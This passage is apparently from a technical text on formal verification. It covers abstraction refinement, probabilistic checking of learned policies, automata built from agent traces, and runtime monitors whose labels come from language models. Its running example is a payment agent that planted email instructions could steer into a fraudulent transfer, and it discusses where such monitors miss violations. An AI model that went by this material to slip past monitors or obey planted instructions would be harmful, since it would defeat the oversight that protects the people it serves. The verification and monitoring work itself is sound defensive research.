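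**Lazy abstraction** avoids repeated work. The basic loop builds a new model after each false alarm and tracks every predicate everywhere. BLAST, a tool by Henzinger and colleagues, instead keeps one tree of the paths it has explored. After a false alarm, it goes back to the point where the counterexample becomes impossible and adds the new predicate only from there on. It can keep the parts of the tree that it has already shown to be safe.

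Different parts of one model can therefore have different levels of detail. In the payment program, only the group "checked, *a* ≠ *p*" needs to be split by *ok*. This gives seven abstract states instead of twelve, and the proof still works. In one test on a 370-line serial driver, BLAST needed 28 predicates in total but never more than 18 at any one point. Five predicates were enough to prove that a 6,473-line floppy-disk driver used its locks correctly, and the check took about two seconds.

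**Craig interpolation** gives a more systematic way to find predicates for a particular point in a program. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains the method. A tool writes the counterexample as a logical formula and cuts it at that point. The formula *A* describes everything before the cut, and *B* describes everything after it, including the violation. If the counterexample is spurious, *A* and *B* contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula *I* that meets three conditions:

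- *A* implies *I*.
- *I* contradicts *B*.
- *I* uses only variables that appear in both *A* and *B*.

For the payment program, with the cut at "checked", the formulas are:

$$A:\; \mathit{ok} \leftrightarrow (a = p) \qquad B:\; \mathit{ok} \wedge a \ne p \qquad I:\; \mathit{ok} \rightarrow a = p$$

*A* records how the program set *ok*. *B* records that the program then paid, which requires *ok* to be true, and that the payee was wrong. The interpolant is the fact about "checked" that rules out the violation, and it contains the predicate that the six-state model lacked. Restricting the interpolant to variables that *A* and *B* share matters more in long programs, where a variable may change many times, because it excludes old values that no longer affect what happens next.

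For a longer counterexample, a tool can compute an interpolant at every point along the path. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added this to BLAST, so that it tracked only the predicates needed at each program location. They applied it successfully to C programs of more than 130,000 lines, which they report was not possible with methods that tracked unnecessary predicates.

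### The Fujitsu processor

The largest test of the original method was on a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing. Clarke and colleagues checked how its components exchanged data over shared connections called buses. The part of the design they tested had about 500 latches, each storing one bit, so it had up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. Two leading model checkers of the time failed to verify it. The new tool automatically abstracted 144 of about 350 variables, finished after three refinements, and found a subtle error that nobody had discovered before.

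The tool was also faster than an ordinary model checker on all seven of the smaller designs tested, even though the ordinary checker already ignored variables that couldn't affect the rule. On the largest of the seven, with 190 variables, the running time fell from 617 seconds to 15.

However, people had already done much of the work of simplifying the Fujitsu design. The full description had about 61,500 lines of code. The check concerned only the buses, so it left out three operational units, which reduced the design to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path (the circuits that carry and process data), which was not useful for this check, leaving about 500 latches. The experiment is good evidence that automatic refinement can finish a check that other tools can't, but experts had chosen the level of detail it started from. A fault in the parts they removed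 would not have appeared in any of the tool's models.

### When the loop does not end

On a finite system, the refinement process always ends if the rule's counterexamples are paths or loops, because each refinement splits at least one group of states and a group with only one real state can't be split. In the worst case, the abstract model becomes as detailed as the real system, and the abstraction saves nothing.

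An infinite system has no such limit, though a few predicates may still be enough. Rümmer's example is a program that computes the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...) by storing two neighbouring numbers, *a* and *b*. The rule is that *a* is never negative. A model that tracks only whether *a* ≥ 0 raises a false alarm, because it groups the reachable states with the unreachable state *a* = 0, *b* = −1, from which *a* becomes −1 at the next step. Adding the predicate *b* ≥ 0 gives a proof for sequences of any length.

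In other cases, the tool keeps finding predicates that are correct but too specific. Jhala and McMillan's *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* gives a three-line program where this happens. Restated in terms of payments, an agent starts with *i* invoices and *j* approvals, and each payment uses up one of each. The rule is that if *i* = *j*, the agent has no approvals left when it stops, which it does when it runs out of invoices.

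Let *x* be the number of invoices left and *y* the number of approvals left. The first false counterexample contains no payments, and analysing it produces predicates such as *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. The next contains one payment and produces *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the one after that contains two, and so on without end. Each refinement rules out runs of only one length. The predicate *x* = *y* would rule out false counterexamples of every length, because two numbers that start equal and fall together stay equal. The predicates *x* = *y*, *i* = *j* and *x* = 0 are enough for a proof.

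Jhala and McMillan address this by restricting the formulas that the interpolation method can use. One version allows no number larger than a limit, which starts at zero and rises only if no interpolant exists within it. The starting limit rules out *x* = 1, so the method has to find a more general formula, and it arrives at *x* = *y*. They proved that if some finite set of predicates is enough to prove the rule, a procedure of this kind will eventually find such a set. Their implementation verified several simple programs on which existing tools never stopped adding predicates.

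*Path Invariants*, by Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, addresses the same weakness. After a false alarm, the tool analyses the fragment of the program that the false alarm's path came from, including its loops, rather than just that path. One analysis can then cover runs that go round a loop any number of times.

No improvement can make the refinement loop end in every case. In their paper on lazy abstraction, Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and rule, whether a sufficient finite set of predicates exists. If a tool has been refining a model for three days, its user may have no way to know whether a proof is an hour away or does not exist. Stopping the tool then leaves the rule neither proved nor refuted.

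### What the replay depends on

The replay in step 3 requires a tool to calculate every possible next state from a description of the real system. Source code can serve as that description, but it rarely covers everything that affects a program.

Henzinger and colleagues encountered this with a 1,281-line Linux driver. BLAST reported a path on which the driver released a lock twice. On that path, the driver detected a fault and called a macro named `BUG()`, which crashes the machine. BLAST did not model the crash, so in its analysis the driver kept running and released the lock again. No new predicate could have removed this alarm, because the code does allow the path if `BUG()` doesn't stop the machine. They instead changed the specification to require correct locking only when no such fault occurs, and BLAST then proved that the driver satisfied it.

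Missing information can also hide a violation. When BLAST had no code for a library function, it assumed that the function didn't affect any predicate it was tracking. If one of those functions had released a lock, BLAST could have passed a faulty driver. Similarly, the proof for the payment program assumes that nothing else changes *a* or *p* between the check and the payment.

A language-model agent has no source code from which a tool can calculate what it will do with every possible email. Testers can still replay a counterexample by giving the agent the emails in question. If it makes the forbidden payment, the violation is real. If it doesn't, a different wording might still lead to the payment, so the testers can't conclude that the alarm was false. They also can't identify the dead-end and bad states, which the method needs to choose a split. Learned policies therefore need other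 methods of refinement.

### Harms that refinement never adds

Refinement starts only when a rule fails, and it adds only predicates that help prove or refute that rule. Suppose the payment program also has a variable for the amount, and a fault multiplies every amount by ten. The rule $\Box(\mathit{paid} \rightarrow a = p)$ still passes on the twelve-state model, so the loop stops without adding the amount to the model. The proof is correct, but it does not detect the fault, and the company overpays every invoice.

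Running the tool for longer or giving it a more detailed description of the program would not help, because no counterexample to this rule depends on the amount. Someone has to notice the harm and write a rule against it, such as requiring the amount paid to equal the amount approved. The tool can then determine which details it needs to check that rule.

Refinement also cannot correct a rule that forbids something harmless. For example, the known-payee rule forbids paying a new supplier's first invoice. The replay confirms that this payment breaks the rule, so the company has to change the rule.

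## Checking a learned policy that has no readable program

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. The network that steers the aircraft and the language model that pays invoices are both learned policies. Their weights contain no readable conditions that could supply a predicate such as *ok* in the payment program. That program also always did the same thing from the same starting state, whereas a language model may pay an invoice correctly ninety-nine times and wrongly the next, so testers have to replay a counterexample many times and count the results. If the network is small, they can instead calculate limits on its outputs for a whole region of inputs.

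Rules for a random agent often limit the probability of an event instead of forbidding it. For example, this rule requires the probability that a run ever contains a wrong payment to be at most 1%:

$$P_{\le 0.01}(\Diamond\,\mathit{wrong\_payment})$$

### Counterexamples to a probability limit

A single run with a wrong payment doesn't break this rule, because the rule allows wrong payments with a probability of up to 1%. A counterexample needs a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than 1%, and that set can be very large. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) show this in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* with a loop, restated here in terms of payments. An agent handles one invoice after another, with a 1% chance of a wrong payment each time, and stops at its first mistake. The most likely failing run has a probability of 1%,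 the next 0.99%, and so on, so it takes 69 runs to refute a limit of 50%. No finite set of runs can refute a rule that the probability must be below 100%, although the agent is certain to make a mistake eventually.

A drawing of the loop with its 1% exit explains the violation better than any list of runs. Chadha and Viswanathan therefore define a counterexample as a small Markov decision process that breaks the limit, together with a simulation relation that links its states to those of the abstract model. Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find a minimal one, where removing any state or step would end the violation.

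A new kind of false alarm also arises, in which the checker overestimates a risk. Suppose 30% of invoices are in a foreign language, and the agent pays 2% of those wrongly but makes no mistakes on the rest. The real risk per invoice is 0.6%, which is within a limit of 1%. If an abstract model merges both kinds of invoice into one state, "invoice read", and allows the behaviour of either kind from that state, the checker has to assume the worse behaviour every time. It therefore calculates a risk of 2% and reports a violation. Replaying a single run would not expose this false alarm, because the agent can in fact read an invoice and pay it wrongly.

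Chadha and Viswanathan instead test whether the real system can match the counterexample's probabilities, using the same links between states. The counterexample reaches a 2% risk on every invoice, but the real system does so on only 30% of them, so the test fails and the tool splits "invoice read" by language. They also proved that an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds for the abstract model also holds for the real system. But their method needs the real system to be already written as a Markov decision process, and a neural network doesn't come with one.

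### Bounding the network over regions of states

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build an abstract model from the network itself. Their policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For each region of states $\hat s$ and each action *a*, they calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the policy π chooses *a*:

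$$\hat\pi_L(\hat s,a) \;\le\; \pi(s,a) \;\le\; \hat\pi_U(\hat s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } \hat s$$

The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest scores each action can get anywhere in the region. Combining one action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others gives an upper limit on its probability. This limit may be higher than the action's true maximum probability, because the extreme scores may occur at different states.

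Bacci and Parker also calculate where each action can lead from each region. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each step has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They proved that the worst case in this model is an upper bound on the real risk:

$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\Diamond^{\le k}\mathit{fail}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits^{\max\max}_{\hat s}(\Diamond^{\le k}\mathit{fail})$$

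The left side is the probability of a failure within *k* steps from a real state *s*. The right side is the same probability from the region containing *s*, assuming that the open choices and the probabilities, within their ranges, make failure as likely as possible.

Wide ranges make the bound useless, so the tool splits regions into smaller ones. Suppose that when the aircraft is 6 to 7 metres out, the network steers inward with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, and any other action takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The risk of leaving the taxiway at the next step is then at most 10%. If splitting the region shows that the probability of steering inward is at least 0.96 between 6 and 6.5 metres, and the aircraft never gets further out than that, the bound falls to 4%.

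To choose a split, the tool samples 1,000 states in the region and looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely. It keeps splitting until every range is narrower than a chosen threshold. Unlike the classical loop, it doesn't start from a counterexample, so it may spend time splitting regions that make no difference to the rule.

Bacci and Parker tested policies for keeping a ball bouncing and for following another car without overtaking it. These are some of their results:

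| Task | Shape of regions | Widest range allowed | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, 20 steps | Octagons | 0.1 | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.5 | 5,895 | 12% | 52 |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

The bounds of 63% and 0% for the ball are for the same task and starting states. The policy is safe for all 20 steps, and the 63% comes entirely from the shape of the regions. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous. Simulating the policy gives an estimate of the real risk, and a large gap between that estimate and the bound suggests that more refinement would help.

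These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the number of steps was usually the most Bacci and Parker could check in three hours. Later work has not solved this scaling problem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that splitting regions can take exponentially many calls to the verification tool. It also describes PT-LiRPA, a newer method that scales better by bounding the probability of an unsafe action within a region.

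Researchers can also build interval models without complete knowledge of the system. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs them either from sampled data, with probabilistic guarantees, or from a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. Using the limit may add steps that never occur in the data and so cause false alarms.

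These methods seem hard to apply to the paying agent, because an optimisation program can search a simple shape such as a region of positions, but not the set of all emails that contain an invoice.

### Training the policy on abstract states

The ranges arise because a network can behave differently at different states within one region. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, prevent this during training by giving the network only the region as input. In one of their examples, a car must build up speed to climb a hill. When the car is at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, the network receives only the intervals 0 to 0.2 for position and 0 to 0.02 for velocity. It has to choose the same action everywhere in that region, so the trained policy is in effect a finite table with one action per region. A tool can read the table by running the network once per region,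 however large the network is.

The abstract model then represents the policy exactly but only approximates the car's movement. To find the next states, the tool applies the action to the whole box and calculates the range of possible results. If the results lie between 0.11 and 0.39 in position and between 0.015 and 0.025 in velocity, they overlap four boxes, and the model includes a step to each one. The car may be unable to reach parts of those boxes, so false alarms are still possible. For a pendulum, the tool falsely reported a violation of the rule that whenever the angle is below zero, the angular velocity must eventually reach zero or more. This happened because the model included a next box that the real pendulum could not enter.

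The size of the boxes affects how well the policy works and how long the check takes. For the pendulum, large boxes worked as well as small ones, and the tool proved in two seconds that the angle stays within 90 degrees. The car on the hill needed smaller boxes to perform well. Proving that it always reaches its destination took 1.3 million abstract states and about 19 minutes.

For a pole balanced on a cart and for a line of four cars, the tool stopped at its limit of ten million states without finding a violation. Jin and colleagues call these properties partially verified, but an unfinished search proves nothing about the states it did not reach. They recommend starting with large boxes and making them smaller until the policy performs as well as one trained normally.

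A similar idea works for language-model agents, although so far without the verification. An agent normally rereads the whole history of its run before each action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the history with a short state that an ordinary program updates after every step:

$$s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action and φ is the program. A language model proposes versions of φ, and a search keeps the ones that still let the agent succeed. This cut the agent's average input by up to 71% on simulated household tasks and up to 57% on simulated science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

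Two histories with the same short state now give the agent the same information, just as two positions in the same box give the car the same information. People can also read φ to see what the agent ignores. For the paying agent, φ might keep the payee, the amount and the approval, and discard the rest of each email, including any planted instructions. But Chittepu and colleagues selected their programs for task success and did not check any safety rule. Checking one would require, besides φ, the probability that the agent takes each action in each state and a model of how the environment responds.

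### Training against counterexamples from a learned model

Jin and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, start with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings and discovers dangerous places only by entering them. Their method alternates between exploration and training in simulation:

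1. The agent explores while a statistical test tracks how often it breaks the safety rule.
2. If violations are too frequent, exploration stops. The method draws boxes around the unsafe states found so far and estimates the probabilities of moving between boxes from the recorded runs.
3. A tool extracts several small counterexamples from this model, each a set of boxes and actions that breaks the probability limit.
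4. The agent practises inside each counterexample, using recorded steps, and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe box. It then resumes exploration.

The classical loop uses a spurious counterexample to improve the model, whereas here a counterexample improves the policy. This table shows the share of episodes without a violation, accumulated over training:

| Environment | Standard training | With counterexamples | Relative gain |
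|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with separate cells | 29.9% | 57.2% | 91% |
| Slippery frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 31% |
| Grid with continuous positions | 54.8% | 68.7% | 25% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 14% |

Ji and Filieri report an average gain of 40.3%, but more than half of it comes from the first grid. On the rover task, the agent also earned less reward than with standard training (0.86 against 0.95).

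The method makes exploration safer but doesn't certify the final policy. Its model must assign every unsafe state the agent has found to an unsafe box, but it treats all unexplored states as safe. An over-approximation would have to treat them as possibly unsafe.

### Automata fitted to agents' traces

Recorded runs are often the only available description of a language-model agent. Several recent systems condense these runs into an automaton, a small diagram of states with labelled steps between them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this in milliseconds, using only positive examples, and uses the automaton to predict an agent's next step and whether the agent will fail.

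Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, first train a small network to predict failure from the steps taken so far. In the process, the network learns to sort steps into 16 or 32 kinds of event. Their algorithm then arranges the recorded event sequences in a tree and merges two points if runs fail about equally often from both and still do after the same next event. The more runs pass through the two points, the closer the failure rates must be for a merge.

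The resulting automata averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and how far ahead they predicted. They kept 90.9% of the network's score for ranking failing runs above safe ones, so a small automaton can capture most of the network's ability to rank runs by risk. However, the learned events have no fixed meaning, and one event may cover several different tools. Huang and colleagues therefore had to attach facts about the actual tool calls to the automaton's steps before checking rules about refunds or cancellations.

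They then checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five rules, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. An ordinary monitor could have found the same violations in the records, but the automaton also shows where the runs diverge and how risky each point is.

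Rules can also refine the automaton. One state had an estimated 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. Huang and colleagues added a rule that the agent must read something between any two changes it makes. This split the state into three, with risks of 9.8% if the agent had complied, 15.8% if it still had to read something before its next change, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to choose the events. They studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. The language model sorts the agent's commands and their outputs into categories, and an algorithm turns 20 runs per computer into a Markov chain, a model in which every move between states is random.

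The chains contain useful information about the agent's strategy. When a much smaller language model received suggestions from the chains one at a time, its successes rose from 1 to 23 out of 60 attempts. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the chains to future work.

A pass on an automaton learned from recorded runs would be only an estimate, because the automaton is not an over-approximation, meaning that it may not include everything the agent can do. It can also contain paths that no run took. Suppose one recorded run is "read invoice, get approval, pay" and another is "read invoice, reject, archive". If the algorithm merges the states after approval and rejection, the automaton contains the path "read invoice, reject, pay". Huang and colleagues therefore compare every violation they find with the original trace before counting it. This comparison cannot reveal behaviour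 that was never recorded. For example, if the agent might pay without reading an invoice but never did so in a recorded run, that payment is missing from both the traces and the automaton.

The number of runs limits how precise the estimate can be. Even if an agent succeeded in all 20 of its recorded runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker who chooses the emails can make them differ.

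### Rare behaviour that sampling misses

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures what happens when a model lacks a behaviour that rarely appears in its data. In the experiments, a language model writes a program that predicts how an environment responds to actions. If the program reproduces a sample of recorded runs, it passes the test, and a planner then uses it to choose actions.

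One environment is a cart on a track, with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right. A wall blocks the way to the large reward. If a random run hits the wall with probability *r*, the probability that *N* independent runs all miss it is:

$$(1-r)^N$$

This formula gives the following results for three positions of the wall:

| Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Chance that 80 runs all miss it |
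|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.1% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.24% | 91% | 82% |

A program that leaves out the wall passes the test whenever the sample contains no collision. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the program matches the sample exactly.

The planner's model predicts a clear path to the large reward, so the planner drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing. With the wall at a position that 1.1% of random runs reach, this happened in all 20 test episodes. The average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct model. An event can therefore be far more common in use than in test data if the agent has a reason to go where the model is wrong.

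More data helps only if the model's writer can learn the rule from it. When the sample included a collision with the wall or with a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a patch on a two-dimensional surface, they recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts, even though every sample included contact with the patch. Aguilar Martín also proves that if the sample contains no contact, no score based only on the sampled steps can distinguish a correct program from one without the obstacle. Knowledge of the obstacle then has to come from another source, such as a written description of the environment.

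Testers need about 3,000 independent runs of the paying agent for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an event that occurs in 0.1% of runs. They can shorten the search by creating the conditions that worry them, for example by planting fraudulent invoices. A failure they find this way is real, but they can't infer much about its frequency in ordinary use from its frequency in these tests.

### Measured abstraction error

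Testers can also measure how far a learned model is from the real system and allow for the difference. Suppose that, from every state, the model's probability for any outcome of the next step is within ε of the true one. Each step adds at most ε to the error, so over *k* steps:

$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\Diamond^{\le k}\mathit{fail}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\Diamond^{\le k}\mathit{fail})\bigr| \;\le\; k\,\varepsilon$$

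If ε is 0.01 and the model predicts a 1% risk over 20 steps, the real risk could be as high as 21%. The allowance for error grows with the length of the run, so long runs need a very accurate model.

The condition "from every state" is also hard to satisfy, because testers can measure the error only where they have data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data never changes in character or that the agent has explored everything. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in the central corridor identifies a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contains none of the forklifts that drive there. A small average error, measured mostly in the corridor, would not reveal the danger.

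Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for each part of the model, updating it as the robot moves, and treating routes with too little data as uncertified. This is a research agenda that hasn't yet been tested as a system. A simple version is already possible for the paying agent. If a run takes a step that its learned automaton doesn't contain, the checker can return "unknown" instead of a pass, and a shield can hold any payment until a person has reviewed it. This will interrupt legitimate work more often if the recorded runs left out many harmless variations.

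## Testing whether the predicates match the world

Most of the methods so far take the labels as given. How labels connect to the world is an older question, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Similarly, a formula in a specification fixes how *known_payee* relates to *transfer*, but only the labelling function connects either word to a bank account. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) study the problem in systems that use a neural network to recognise concepts and logical rules to draw conclusions from them.

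### Why more predicates don't correct a wrong label

Suppose a model checker proves the 8-metre rule for the aircraft, but the position in its model is the network's estimate $\widehat{\mathit{cte}}$. The proof then establishes the first formula below, while the airport cares about the second:

$$\Box\,(|\widehat{\mathit{cte}}| \le 8) \qquad\qquad \Box\,(|\mathit{cte}| \le 8)$$

The proof's result about the estimate applies to the aircraft only if the aircraft is within 8 metres whenever the estimate is. Whether that premise holds depends on the camera, the network and the weather, and no step of the proof supports it. The "appropriate" condition on abstractions doesn't support it either, because it only compares the labels of merged states. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) makes this kind of premise explicit. Its theorem that the monitor's verdicts are sound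 assumes a labelling function that never assigns an incorrect predicate and never omits a relevant one.

Refinement can't supply the premise, because a wrong label that lets a rule pass produces no counterexample. Adding predicates by hand has a limit too. Let $o(w)$ be the camera image that the world produces in state *w*. Every predicate computed from the image is a function of $o(w)$, so for two states $w_1$ and $w_2$:

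$$o(w_1) = o(w_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(o(w_1)) = p(o(w_2)) \quad\text{for every predicate } p$$

If glare makes the view from 9 metres identical to the view from 7, no predicate computed from that image can separate the two positions. Even if engineers split the abstract states until every possible image had its own, the two positions would still share one. A longer history of images helps separate them only if some earlier image differed.

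More often the two images differ and the network misreads one of them. A better function of the image then exists, but finding it requires images whose true positions are known. Similarly, in the planted email case, a labelling function that records the source of each line of text could distinguish the email from the bank's account data, but people would have to discover the error before they knew to record the source.

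### When a second source helps

A second sensor can provide information that the image lacks. If a satellite receiver puts the aircraft 9 metres out while the network estimates 7 metres, a controller can stop the aircraft without knowing which is right. For the agent that makes payments, a lookup in the bank's records can replace a judgement about text, and an attacker can't change those records by writing an email.

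How much a second source helps depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of departures from the taxiway and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps. If their errors are independent, combining them gives:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Departures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 1% |
| Either detector is enough | 0.25% | 2% |
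| Both must agree | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Suppose both detectors use cameras, and fog blinds both of them in 4% of departures. Each detector still misses 5% overall, but the pair now misses just over 4% when a detection by either one is enough, sixteen times the figure in the table. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this, so testers have to count the cases where both fail.

Asking the same classifier again usually adds least of all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a mining robot that can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It estimates a 30% chance that a certain square contains gold. If it treats each dig there as fresh evidence, its belief that it has found gold after *k* digs is:

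$$1 - 0.7^k$$

The faulty calculation treats each dig in the same square as an independent 30% chance of finding gold, so the probability rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30%, because the square either has gold or doesn't. An agent trained with the faulty calculation dug repeatedly in the same places before heading for the depot.

Extra predicates from the same image can still help by marking conditions in which the position estimate is unreliable. If tests on labelled images show that most large position errors occur in strong glare, a rule can require the aircraft to slow down whenever *glare* holds. This doesn't correct the estimate, and *glare* needs testing as well, but the aircraft moves slowly when the estimate is least reliable. The predicate comes from the labelled tests, and nothing in a refinement loop would have led to its addition.

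### How small errors add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step sounds low. Over 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

A common remedy is to report a violation only after two consecutive detections. Each of the 199 pairs of neighbouring steps has a 0.01² chance of being a double false alarm, so the chance of a false report per run falls to about 2%.

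Both figures depend on independence, which is rarely realistic for a camera. Glare lasts for many frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In each row of the next table, 1% of all steps are false alarms, but they are spread differently:

| When false alarms occur | Runs with an alarm, one detection enough | Runs with an alarm, two in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 87% | 2% |
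| In bursts of five steps | about a third | about a third |
| At every step of 1% of runs | 1% | 1% |

Correlation makes the first rule perform better than calculated and can make the second perform far worse. With bursts of five, the second rule gives almost no benefit.

It still has its cost, which is missed hazards. Suppose the detector recognises a real hazard 95% of the time at each step, again independently:

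| Hazard lasts | Reported if one detection is enough | Reported if two in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 0% |
| 2 steps | 99.8% | 90% |
| 3 steps | 99.99% | 95% |

A departure from the taxiway normally lasts for many frames, so the aircraft's monitor can wait for a second consecutive detection before reporting it. The same rule would miss a fraudulent transfer, because the transfer is a single event.

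A separate problem is that even an accurate sensor's detections can often be wrong when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a robot on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, it would correctly detect a machine 198 times and falsely detect one 106 times, so only 65% of its detections would be correct. If the same sensor were used for a hazard that occurs once in a thousand steps, only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

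The temporal operator determines how long an error matters. "Once in the past" stays true after its condition has been met once. If a labelling function wrongly reads an approval into one email in a thousand, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand independent emails. After one such error, the approval rule permits that transfer for the rest of the run. Similarly, an "always" rule stays violated after one false alarm. For this reason, Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version of their monitor that restarts the formula after each verdict, so that auditors can count violations in a long log.

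### Language models as labelling functions

Alamdari and colleagues measured how well language models label events, and whether they can check temporal rules without a formula. They collected logs of language-model agents delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and doing simulated science tasks. The rules included delivering package 2 before package 1, and going through a door immediately after opening it. In one approach, a language model read the log and the rules and judged every step. The other approach used a language model only to decide which predicates held at each step, and a conventional monitor evaluated the formulas.

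The second approach found violations more reliably. Small labelling models combined with the monitor matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true labels for every step didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that the judges struggled mainly with following events over time.

This comparison favours the monitor in one respect. The right answers came from the same monitor running on perfect labels, so only labelling errors could count against it, and a badly written formula would not have shown up. The labelling errors themselves varied greatly between tasks:

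| Labelling model | Truck deliveries | Cooking | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Every model got more than one in five labels wrong on the truck deliveries. This may be because some of the predicates, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions as well as the current one. If so, a larger model won't help unless it also receives the history, or a program keeps track of the loading areas.

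Even at 98% accuracy, about five of the 250 labels in a run of 50 steps with five predicates would be wrong. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. If a predicate is true at 2% of steps, a labelling function that always returns "false" is 98% accurate but never detects the event.

To test temporal reasoning separately from labelling, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs that were trivial to label, with lines such as a red oval appearing beside a deer. The models had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed at a later step. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to near chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. The strongest models handled this rule well but were less accurate on a more complex rule with 16 possible sequences of events. Their accuracy also fell when they had to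 check up to 20 rules at once or when each step described more objects. Rewriting the rules more precisely, or adding the formula, did not reliably improve results.

The models named in the study date from 2025 or earlier and worked without tools, so current ones probably do better. But a monitor can track "once φ" exactly over any distance with one stored bit, so there is little reason to use a language model for that part.

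### Predicates as distances between images

For a robot with a camera, writing a separate classifier for every predicate is slow. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let engineers define a predicate with example images instead. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on many images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The predicate holds if the current embedding $z_t$ is close enough to at least one of the examples *G*:

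$$\min_{g \in G}\, \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In one example, the reference images show a gripper that isn't holding the object, and the threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The predicate "not grasped" therefore becomes false at the fourth frame, which is when the gripper grasps the object.

The predicate's accuracy depends on ε, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways, both using runs whose true labels are known. One way is to choose the value with the best F1 score, which balances precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) against recall (the share of actual positives that the predicate detects).

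The other way uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guarantee. For each of *n* calibration runs, it records the largest distance at any frame where the predicate was really true. It sorts these *n* distances and takes the one in position:

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 40 calibration runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest calibration score. The detector then has at least a 90% chance of catching *every* frame in a new run where the predicate is true. This guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means it comes from the same conditions. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives.

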